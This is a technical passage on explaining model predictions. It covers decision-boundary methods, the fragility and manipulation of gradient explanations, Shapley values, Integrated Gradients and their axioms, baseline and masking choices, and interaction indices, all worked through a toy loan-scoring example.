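A method can explain the nearest part of the decision boundary instead of the score around the input. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that this is closer to what people want to know. They say that someone whose mortgage application fails may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what could have changed the bank's decision. They add that a classifier's probabilities are often poorly calibrated because its designers usually optimize it for correct decisions.

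The method finds the training cases with the opposite decision that are closest to the input, and draws a line from the input to each of them. It repeatedly halves each line to find where the decision switches, and keeps the switching point nearest to the input. This requires only a few line searches, however many variables there are. The method then generates cases on both sides of that point and fits a linear classifier to the model's decisions on them. The classifier's coefficients form a vector perpendicular to its boundary, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues interpret this vector as the direction of the smallest change that would switch the decision.

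Suppose the search for the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1) uses the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1) from the bank's records. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1), scores exactly 1.25, so the search hits the boundary at the first attempt. The direction perpendicular to the boundary there is (0.5, 0.5, 1). Salary and payslips now have positive coefficients, unlike in the gradient or LIME. Savings still have the largest coefficient, but the applicant cannot raise them further, so the coefficients alone would be bad advice. The boundary point is more useful to her because it shows that she would be approved with half the payslips and anything above half a salary.

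The explanation also changes for the approved applicant. The boundary point nearest to her position, (1, 1, 1), is about (0.76, 0.76, 0.68), and the direction perpendicular to the boundary there is (0.76, 0.76, 1). This direction gives savings about a third more weight than salary, whereas the gradient at her position gives all three variables equal weight.

In tests on standard tables of data, the method approximated the nearest part of the boundary better than LIME and another surrogate method, MAPLE. It was designed for that task, so the comparison does not show that its explanations are more useful. For images, Vlassopoulos and colleagues first train a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, then measure distances between these compressed versions. They tested this on artificial pictures of flowers, which they had divided into two classes by quantities such as petal length.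 The method accurately recovered the coefficients of these quantities from the decisions of a classifier trained on the pictures. Such an explanation requires someone to label images with these attributes, and the method needs access to training cases. It also describes just one part of the boundary, so the applicant in the middle of the square would learn about only one of the four sides.

*A Model Explanation System* (2016) also works from yes-or-no decisions, but produces rules, such as "at least $1,700 spent in country X" for a fraud alert. It looks for the simple rule with the largest gap between the shares of positive and negative cases that satisfy it. If the eight possible loan applicants are equally common, "has savings" holds for the one approved applicant and three of the seven refused ones, so the gap is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. The rules for salary and payslips have the same gap, even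 though savings have a term of their own in the score.

### Small changes in the input

Suppose a bank scores couples by the larger of their two incomes, max(x1, x2). The gradient is (1, 0) for a couple at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) for a couple at (0.99, 1.00). The two couples are almost identical and both score 1, but the gradient explains each score by a different income.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for this effect in an image classifier. They took 512 photographs that the network classified correctly and made changes that were too small to notice and did not alter the label. Some changes were random, moving each pixel value up or down by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Others came from an algorithm that searched for the change that would alter the explanation most. Even after the random changes, on average, fewer than 30% of the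 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the network. The overall shape of the importance maps stayed about the same under the random changes, so the maps look more alike than the low overlap implies. The deliberate changes altered the maps more, in one case moving the most important region from a truck to the cloud above it.

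The size of the effect depends on curvature, or how quickly the slopes change from place to place. For a small step, the change in the gradient is approximately the matrix of second derivatives multiplied by the step. Ghorbani and colleagues show why having many variables makes this worse, using a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum. As in the million-variable example of the previous section, many tiny changes to the inputs, aligned with the weights, add up to a large change in the sum and therefore in the slopes. In this model all the derivatives grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only in a network with more units, such as the one that computes the larger income.

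Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, slightly altered images so that their explanations closely resembled a chosen target while the model's scores stayed close to the original ones. In one example, a photograph of a dog was given the explanation of a cat photograph. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, using 100 images per method. The predicted label never changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

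Their account of the cause is geometric. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. A ReLU network has sharp creases wherever a unit switches. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing the explanation from a copy of the network in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces each ReLU:

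softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)).

A large β gives almost the original ReLU, and a small β rounds off the crease. They prove that the direction of the gradient can change by at most β·C·d over a distance d along the surface, where C depends on the weights. In their experiments, lowering β brought back the original explanations of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can aim at the smoothed explanation directly, though with much less success.

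The larger income equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 gives the couple at (1.00, 0.99) a gradient of about (0.502, 0.498), and swapping the incomes only swaps these two numbers. But the explanation is stable because it describes the smoothed function, which gives the couple a score of 1.69, rather than the function that made the decision, which gives them 1.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragile explanations are not errors, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that sensitivity differs between them. Among other defences, they suggest training networks to be less nonlinear. The explanation would then at least still describe the function that makes the decision.

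None of this protects against someone who controls the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses the fact that real data usually occupy a thin surface within the input space. One can change a model's slopes in the directions that leave this surface without changing any score on the surface. For example, suppose every real applicant's payslips match the declared salary, so x1 = x2. A bank could then add x2 − x1 to its loan function without affecting any real decision. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) would become (0, 2, 1), so the declared salary would seem irrelevant.

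In a 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list manipulation among the well-documented failures of attribution methods and recommend a ten-item checklist of what to report with an attribution. For LIME and its relatives, they stress the distribution of the altered copies, because it defines what "local" means. Reporting it would let a reader see that two explanations of one salary disagree only because one used a width of 0.5 and the other a width of 2. It would not expose a bank that had added x2 − x1 to its formula, since someone would have to query the model with applicants whose payslips do not match their salaries to find that.

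## How do methods split a score by comparing the input with a baseline?

For the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1), the gradient and LIME both assign 0 to salary and payslips. Other methods compare the input with a baseline, which can be far from it, and divide the difference between the two scores among the variables. If the baseline is an approved applicant at (1, 1, 1), who scores one point more, the method must assign that one-point difference to some of the refused applicant's variables.

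### Removing one variable at a time

The simplest such method replaces one variable with its baseline value, keeps the others as they are, and records how far the score drops. With x′ as the baseline,

contribution of variable i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).

Leave-one-out, called occlusion when applied to patches of an image, replaces one variable at a time with its baseline value and attributes the drop in score to that variable. It needs only one score for the input and one more per variable. For the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), replacing any one variable lowers the score from 2 to 1. The attribution is therefore (1, 1, 1), which adds up to 3, although there are only 2 points to explain. The method counts the point from x1·x2 twice, because replacing either factor removes it.

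When one variable can substitute for another, the total of the contributions is too small. The bank that scores couples by their larger income gives a score of 1 to a couple with incomes of 1.00 and 0.99. Removing the first income lowers the score by 0.01, and removing the second doesn't change it, so the two contributions add up to only 1% of the score. All these contributions correctly measure the effect of removing one variable alone, but they are not shares of the score.

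### The Shapley value

Both totals are wrong because the method removes each variable only while all the others are present. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, how to divide a team's winnings among its players, also considers smaller teams. Applied to a model, it starts from the baseline and switches the variables to the input's values one after another, noting how much each switch adds to the score. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. Let v(S) be the score when the variables in the set S have the input's values and the rest have the baseline's. With d variables there are d! orders, and the Shapley value of variable i is

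(1/d!) × the sum, over all orders, of v(variables before i, together with i) − v(variables before i).

For the loan applicant, savings add 1 point in all six orders. Salary adds 1 point in the three orders where it comes after payslips and nothing in the other three, where payslips add the point instead. The averages are 0.5 for salary, 0.5 for payslips and 1 for savings, which sum to 2. The averages always sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, because the steps in each order add up to that difference. For the couple at (1.00, 0.99), the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495.

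Many orders share the same set of earlier variables, so one can sum over sets instead of orders. Each set S that does not contain i gets the weight |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, where |S| is its size. This still requires 2^d scores, so software has to estimate the values for all but the smallest inputs. SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that changes all the variables together instead of one after another. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

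contribution of variable i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope for variable i along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the variable moves. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three variables equal α, so the gradient of the loan function is (α, α, 1). The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, and each variable moves a distance of 1, so the attribution is again (0.5, 0.5, 1).

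The contributions sum to the difference between the two scores, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method also credits an input that has saturated, where the plain gradient is zero. For the applicant with savings of 0.9 at the bank that counts savings only up to 0.5, the slope is 1 for the first five ninths of the way from 0 to 0.9 and 0 after that, so savings contribute 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

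In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. With 20 points, each at the end of its step, the loan applicant gets (0.525, 0.525, 1), a total of 2.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is not close enough.

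They also used the method to find faults in models. A model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on the loan function, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, (1, 0), because x1 is always the smaller variable along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5), because the minimum stays at 0 until both variables have changed. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".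 The Shapley value uses only inputs that mix the two endpoints, such as (1, 0) and (0, 3), while Integrated Gradients uses only inputs on the line between them.

### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish the effects of a bad attribution method from those of a badly behaved model or of altering the input. They therefore relied on axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Each axiom excludes some otherwise plausible method, and several have counterparts in Shapley's theory.

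*Completeness* requires the attributions to sum to the score minus the baseline's score. One-at-a-time removal and the gradient times the input both violate it, since each gives the loan applicant a total of 3. Completeness implies a weaker axiom, *sensitivity*, which requires a variable to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that variable and have different scores. The plain gradient violates even sensitivity for the applicant with savings of 0.9.

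The *dummy* axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any variable that the function does not use, so a method cannot spread credit evenly over everything in the application form. *Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two variables that play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This rules out adding the variables in a single fixed order. If salary is always added before payslips, the loan applicant's attribution is (0, 1, 1), which has the correct total but gives the salary no credit.

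*Linearity* requires the attribution for a sum of models to be the sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates this with an example: if a score is the weighted average of several models' scores, its attribution should be the same weighted average of their attributions. Without linearity, a method could give 0 to unused variables and divide the total equally among the others, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. This rule satisfies completeness, dummy and symmetry, but it assigns 2/3 to each of the loan applicant's variables, even though savings have a term of their own.

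*Implementation invariance* requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The networks

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, which replaces each derivative with the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input, gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another backward method, fails as well, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that pass.

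For the loan function, the axioms allow only one attribution. Linearity lets us treat x1·x2 and x3 separately. Dummy and completeness give the whole point from x3 to savings. The point from x1·x2 belongs to salary and payslips, and symmetry divides it equally between them. Sarpong and Commey outline how the same reasoning proves Shapley's general theorem. Any v can be written as a weighted sum of functions that are each worth 1 when every member of some group of variables is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms divide each of these equally among the group's members, which determines the whole attribution.

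Shapley's theorem covers only methods that use mixtures of the input and the baseline. More methods are possible if they can also use the points in between. Sundararajan and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Friedman to argue that the only methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance are those that accumulate the gradient along a path. Averages over several paths must also be allowed, since the Shapley value is such an average. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry.

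These theorems show that a method follows from its axioms, but the axioms can be disputed. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other requirements. Sarpong and Commey add that each characterization of Integrated Gradients fixes the kind of method and the path in advance, and they cite a proof that no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once. The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use.

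### Choosing a baseline and a path

With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1) still gets the attributions (0, 0, 1), which don't explain why she was refused. She scored one point less than the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1), and with that applicant as the baseline, both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give her (−0.5, −0.5, 0). These attributions split the lost point equally between her missing salary and missing payslips. The results differ because the first comparison explains why she got 1 point rather than 0, while the second explains why she got 1 rather than 2.

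Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no information, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. A score near zero is not enough by itself. For example, a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, would be a poor baseline for a picture of an elephant because the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. With a black baseline, black pixels always get an attribution of 0, which is also a weakness of multiplying the gradient by the input.

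Shifting the savings scale to run from 1 to 2 doubled the gradient times the input in the previous section. Here the shift has no effect as long as the baseline also moves from 0 to 1. If the baseline stays at 0, which no longer corresponds to any applicant, full savings contribute 2 instead of 1.

Instead of using a single baseline, a method can average over many, usually cases from the training data. The total to explain is then the input's score minus the average score of those cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that no possible input may have that average score, in which case it is odd to ask why the input got its score rather than the average.

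In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump in a two-variable function around a circle and used Integrated Gradients to explain a fixed input far from the bump. The attribution changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input, and they call these effects shadows. Because the scores at both ends stay practically the same, completeness keeps the total attribution practically fixed, so whatever one variable gains, the other loses.

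Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the line with a probability distribution. For an image, the path starts with broad noise that is the same for every image and ends with narrow noise centred on the actual pixels. At each stage the method averages the score over samples and attributes the changes in this average to the variables. A distant bump has less influence because the early averages cover a wide area. Reveal-IG weakened the shadows but did not remove them.

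The Shapley value reveals each variable in a single jump. In the same experiments, Murphy and Shrestha divided each jump into k smaller steps and averaged over the orders. As k grew, the attributions moved from Shapley's towards those of Reveal-IG. On 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they reported. However, its attributions add up to a change in the averaged score, and the final average still includes some noise, so they do not exactly explain the image's own score. For tables of data, the method also combines values from different people, which can produce impossible combinations.

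### What it means to remove a variable

Most models cannot produce a score when a variable is missing, so all these methods need a masking rule to choose a replacement value. This can be zero, the variable's average, or a value sampled from the data. Independent sampling draws replacements from any case at random, while conditional sampling draws only from cases that match the values still present.

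The rules can give very different results when variables are correlated. Suppose the bank's records contain four equally common types of applicant: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Salary and payslips always match, and savings are independent of both. Each applicant on record then gets the same score from three formulas: the original x1·x2 + x3; x2 + x3, which ignores the declared salary; and the manipulated x1·x2 + x3 + (x2 − x1) from the end of the previous section. The table lists the Shapley values of salary, payslips and savings for the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1).

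| Masking rule | x1·x2 + x3 | x2 + x3 | x1·x2 + x3 + (x2 − x1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5, 1 |
| Average | 0.375, 0.375, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.125, 0.875, 0.5 |
| Independent sampling | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75, 0.5 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

Conditional sampling gives the three formulas the same attributions, because it uses only applicants who exist, and the formulas agree on all of them. Salary therefore gets 0.25 even under the formula that ignores it. An applicant with a salary must also have payslips, so learning that she has a salary raises her expected score.

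The other rules create off-data inputs, such as an applicant with a full salary and no payslips. The manipulated formula subtracts a point from this applicant's score, and the salary of a real applicant then gets a negative attribution. Integrated Gradients keeps salary equal to payslips along its whole line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), but it also gives (−0.5, 1.5, 1) for the manipulated formula, because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one without the other.

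*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* describes this difference as one between weaker and stronger forms of implementation invariance. Every masking rule guarantees equal attributions for models that agree on all inputs, but only conditional sampling does so for models that agree only on realistic inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about which rule to use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They call independent sampling "interventional" and say it is true to the model because it credits only variables that the model uses. They say conditional sampling, which they call "observational", is true to the data because it shares credit among variables that carry the same information.

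The difference between independent and conditional sampling is easy to calculate for a linear model. Chen and colleagues use the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input (1, 1, 1). Independent sampling gives each variable its weight times its distance from its average, so the scores are (1, 2, 3) regardless of any correlations. If x2 and x3 are normally distributed with correlation ρ, conditional sampling gives x2 a score of 2 + ρ/2 and x3 a score of 3 − ρ/2. Both scores approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

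Chen and colleagues used health survey data from 25,535 people to fit a linear model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index. Independent sampling gave body mass index no credit, while conditional sampling gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and other variables in the model. Conditional sampling could therefore help an auditor detect whether a model relies indirectly on a variable it officially excludes, although they note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

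They support each side of their argument with an experiment. The first used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they took the variables with the highest attributions, up to ten, replaced their values with the averages, and recorded the change in predicted risk. The ranking from independent sampling lowered the risk much more. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change in the score (here the log odds of default) that such a replacement causes. The experiment confirms that the attributions measure what their definition implies, but it does not show that a real applicant could change one variable without affecting the others.

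In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent sampling did. But independent sampling did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression method that spreads weight over correlated variables. For discovering genes, choosing a suitable model was therefore faster than changing the explanation method, since fitting the elastic net took seconds and preparing for conditional sampling took six hours.

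Kumar and colleagues see a problem with either choice. Independent sampling makes the explanation depend on how the model extrapolates to inputs absent from its training data. In their example, a model has inputs x1, x2 and x3, and x3 is always the product of the other two in the data. Sampling x3 independently almost always breaks that relation, and the model's scores for the resulting inputs may have nothing to do with what it learned.

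Conditional sampling, however, requires the distribution of the missing variables for each of the 2^d possible sets of known ones, so someone has to build a separate model of the data. The result also depends on which variables the explanation lists. Suppose the bank's score were x2·x3, payslips times savings, with the same four types of applicant. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), payslips and savings each get 0.375. If the explanation also lists the declared salary, which the formula ignores and which always matches the payslips, savings get 0.417, while payslips and salary get 0.167 each. Savings now appear more than twice as important as payslips, although the salary adds no information. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree only because one listed a redundant variable.

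Knowledge of causes can settle some of these cases. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If salaries produce payslips, the salary would get all the credit that the two share. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead bases credit on what would happen if someone set a variable to its value. If salary and payslips merely had a common cause, setting the salary would not change the payslips, and the result would match that of independent sampling. If the salary produced the payslips, it would get credit through them even in the formula x2 + x3. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst knows, or assumes, about causes.

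A method's name may not show which rule it follows. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations, but that their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, samples the missing variables independently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice between these rules as a source of controversy.

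Chen and colleagues are right that the two rules suit different questions, and someone contesting a bank's refusal needs an explanation of the formula the bank actually used. The observational attribution would not show her whether the bank uses her declared salary or ignores it. But the interventional attribution is only as relevant as the off-data inputs it averages over, so she would also need to know what kinds of imaginary applicants those were. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by rewriting the inputs as independent variables. If the bank merged salary and payslips into one variable, for example, both sampling rules would give that variable 0.5 and savings 0.5 under all three formulas.

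### Credit for variables that made no difference

Some objections to Shapley values apply even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study models with yes-or-no inputs, where every combination of inputs is equally likely. They look for sets of variables whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other values are, and which lose this guarantee if any variable is removed. They call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

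One of their examples amounts to a bank policy. The bank approves an employed applicant (x1 = 1) if she has payslips (x2 = 1), and an applicant who is not employed if she has savings (x3 = 1). It refuses an employed applicant with savings but no payslips, (1, 0, 1). Her savings are irrelevant, because being employed without payslips guarantees refusal. Yet with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, savings get a Shapley value of +1/8, alongside −1/4 for employment and −3/8 for payslips. The three values add up to −1/2, the difference between her refusal and the average outcome of 1/2.

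Savings get credit because the average includes orders in which savings come before employment. Learning only that an applicant has savings raises her chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4, since she might not be employed. Conversely, for an applicant at (1, 1, 1), employment is relevant because employment and payslips together guarantee her approval, but its Shapley value is 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

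In this policy, the irrelevant variable still ranks below the relevant ones for the refused applicant. Huang and Marques-Silva searched functions of three and four variables and found cases where an irrelevant variable ranks above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

If the model outputs a score instead of a yes or no, two variables are enough for Shapley values to give more credit to a variable that had no effect than to the one that determined the score. Suppose a bank gives every existing customer a score of 1, and gives new customers 2 if they have savings and −2 if they do not. An existing customer with savings scores 1, and would score the same without savings. Suppose also that half the applicants are existing customers and half have savings, independently of each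 other, so that the average score is 0.5. Being an existing customer adds 0.5 to the expected score if we learn it first, but subtracts 0.5 if we already know about the savings. Having savings adds 1 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second. Averaged over the two orders, her Shapley values are 0 for being an existing customer and 0.5 for having savings.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes from such cases that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, and traces the problem to sets of variables that should not count. That judgement is too broad if the aim is to explain how her score differs from the average and how each fact would change one's expectation of it, because Shapley values correctly describe both. But most people who read a ranking of reasons for a refusal think it shows what the refusal depended on. The examples show that this reading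 can be wrong even when the calculation is exact and the variables are independent.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose another measure that lists all the minimal guaranteeing sets and ranks variables by how often they appear, with more weight for smaller sets. Irrelevant variables then always get 0. Changing v can also repair the Shapley value. Let v(S) be 1 if the values of the variables in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant variable never changes this v, so the dummy axiom gives it 0. A relevant variable always gets a positive share. For the refused applicant at (1, 0, 1), employment and payslips get 1/2 each and savings get 0.

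Any such repair is likely to take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a variable is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is 0 exactly when a variable is irrelevant would solve the harder problem, so no polynomial-time method can compute it for these circuits unless P = NP. The repaired scores also depend on off-data inputs, because a guarantee has to hold for every combination of values. If a bank's formula would treat an applicant with a full salary and no payslips differently, that can make a variable relevant even though no such person has ever applied.

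## What goes wrong when variables act together?

The loan function x1·x2 + x3 gives the applicant at (1, 1, 1) a score of 2, and both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide it as (0.5, 0.5, 1). Now consider a second bank with the same threshold of 1.25 and the formula

g(x1, x2, x3) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3.

This bank also gives her 2 points. Since g is linear, her attributions are its weights, again (0.5, 0.5, 1). The two explanations are identical, but if she loses her salary, her score falls to 1.5 at the second bank, which still approves her, and to 1 at the first, which refuses her.

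The refused applicant at (0, 0, 1) has the same problem in reverse. Compared with the approved applicant, she gets (−0.5, −0.5, 0) at both banks. A full salary without payslips would raise her score to 1.5 at the second bank but would not change it at the first.

Both attributions are correct. The first formula gives one point for salary and payslips together, and the second gives half a point for each, but a list with one number per variable can't show that difference.

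*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But masking "never" makes the model's score for the review negative, because the remaining words are "Her acting fails to impress".

Suppose, as an invented example, that the sentence scores 1 with both "never" and "fails" or with neither, and −1 with only one of them. Removing either word from the full sentence lowers the score by 2, so leave-one-out gives each word +2, as if "fails" were praise. Adding either word to the version with neither also lowers the score by 2. If the other words stay in place, the Shapley value averages the two effects and gives each word 0. Neither method's score shows that the effect of "fails" depends on "never".

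### Interaction and correlation

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe an interaction as the extent to which one variable's influence on the prediction depends on another variable. They stress that this concerns the model's behaviour and not the correlation between its inputs. One can measure it with a second difference. As before, v(S) is the score when only the variables in S have the input's values. For two variables i and j outside S, the second difference is

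v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

When S is empty, the second difference for salary and payslips is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the loan function and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 in g. For "never" and "fails", it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Correlation is a property of the data. If all eight possible loan applicants are equally common, salary and payslips are uncorrelated, but they interact in the loan function. If the bank's records contain only applicants whose payslips match their salaries, the two variables are perfectly correlated, but they don't interact in g.

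But correlation can hide an interaction. In those records, salary and payslips are either both 0 or both 1, so the loan function and g agree on every applicant. We can tell which one the bank uses only by testing an input that doesn't occur in the records, such as an applicant with a salary but no payslips.

Correlated data may also lead a model to learn interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) examined a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted Boston house prices from 13 variables. Most of the influential pairs of variables were substitutes, meaning their interaction partly cancelled their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues think this is because the variables are correlated. Their explanation is plausible, since a second variable adds little if it repeats information from the first, but they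 did not test it.

### Giving joint effects their own numbers

One remedy is to attribute part of the score to groups of variables. An interaction index of order k assigns a number to every group of up to k variables, so an index of order 2 covers single variables and pairs. For the loan applicant, it should ideally assign 1 to the pair of salary and payslips, 1 to savings and 0 to everything else. For g, it should return the three weights and 0 for every pair.

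As in the previous section, any v can be written as a weighted sum of functions, one for each group of variables, that equal 1 when every member of the group is present and 0 otherwise. An index could report all the weights, but there are 2^d of them. An index limited to groups of at most k variables has to assign the effects of larger groups to smaller ones, and linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness no longer determine how. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the extra requirements that single out each of the main indices.

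The oldest of these, the *Shapley interaction index*, gives each pair a weighted average of its second differences over all sets S of other variables. Single variables keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole difference from the baseline. Adding the pair values changes that total, so the loan applicant's numbers add up to 3 instead of 2. The average can also hide an interaction. Suppose three people vote and a motion needs two votes to pass. If the third voter abstains, the other two have a second difference of 1, because neither can carry the motion alone. If the third votes in favour, either of them is enough, and the second difference is −1. The index averages these to 0 for every pair, a result Dhamdhere and colleagues find hard to accept for a majority vote.

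The *Shapley-Taylor index* satisfies completeness. At order 2, it gives a single variable the change in score from adding that variable alone to the baseline. For a pair, it puts all the variables in a random order, takes the second difference with S as the set of variables that come before both members, and averages over all orders. This divides the effect of a larger group equally among the pairs inside it. At order k, when t variables act together, each of the C(t, k) groups of size k among them gets 1/C(t, k) of the effect.

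*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats the index as a surrogate for v, choosing a number for each group of variables so that, for every set S, the numbers of all the groups inside S add up to approximately v(S). It requires an exact match for the baseline and the full input, and minimizes a weighted squared error over the other sets. The paper proves that only one index of this kind satisfies all four axioms. At order 1, this index is the Shapley value.

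*Second-order Integrated Gradients* applies Integrated Gradients twice. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced it under the name Integrated Hessians. In the loan function, the contribution of salary is x1·x2/2, which is itself a function of the inputs, so it can be divided among the variables in the same way. At (1, 1, 1), salary and payslips contribute 0.25 each, which adds up to the original contribution of 0.5. Butler and colleagues show that the second-order numbers always sum to the original contribution, and that every pair of variables gets 0 if the model is a sum of one-variable functions.

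The table compares the four indices at order 2 for a product of two variables and a product of three. Every variable is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, so each product adds one point to the output.

| Index | x1·x2: each variable | x1·x2: the pair | x1·x2·x3: each variable | x1·x2·x3: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
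| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Second-order Integrated Gradients | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

### Which index to believe

All four indices distinguish the loan function from g, but only Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assign the whole point from x1·x2 to the pair. Second-order Integrated Gradients assigns half of it to the single variables, although neither adds anything alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. In their example, x1 + x1·x2², five ninths of the joint effect leaks. Second-order Integrated Gradients also relies on second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear piece of a ReLU network, so users often have to modify the network first, such as by replacing each ReLU with a smooth function.

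To avoid the leakage, Baniecki and colleagues keep one variable at its input value and measure how much its attribution changes when another is added. With Integrated Gradients, salary gets 0 when the payslips are missing and 0.5 when they are present, so adding the payslips raises its attribution by 0.5. The change can depend on which variable is added. In the example with the square, adding x2 raises the attribution of x1 by a third of the joint effect, while adding x1 raises that of x2 by two thirds. The difference arises because Integrated Gradients gives the squared variable twice as large a share of the product, not because x1 has more causal influence on x2 than x2 has on x1.

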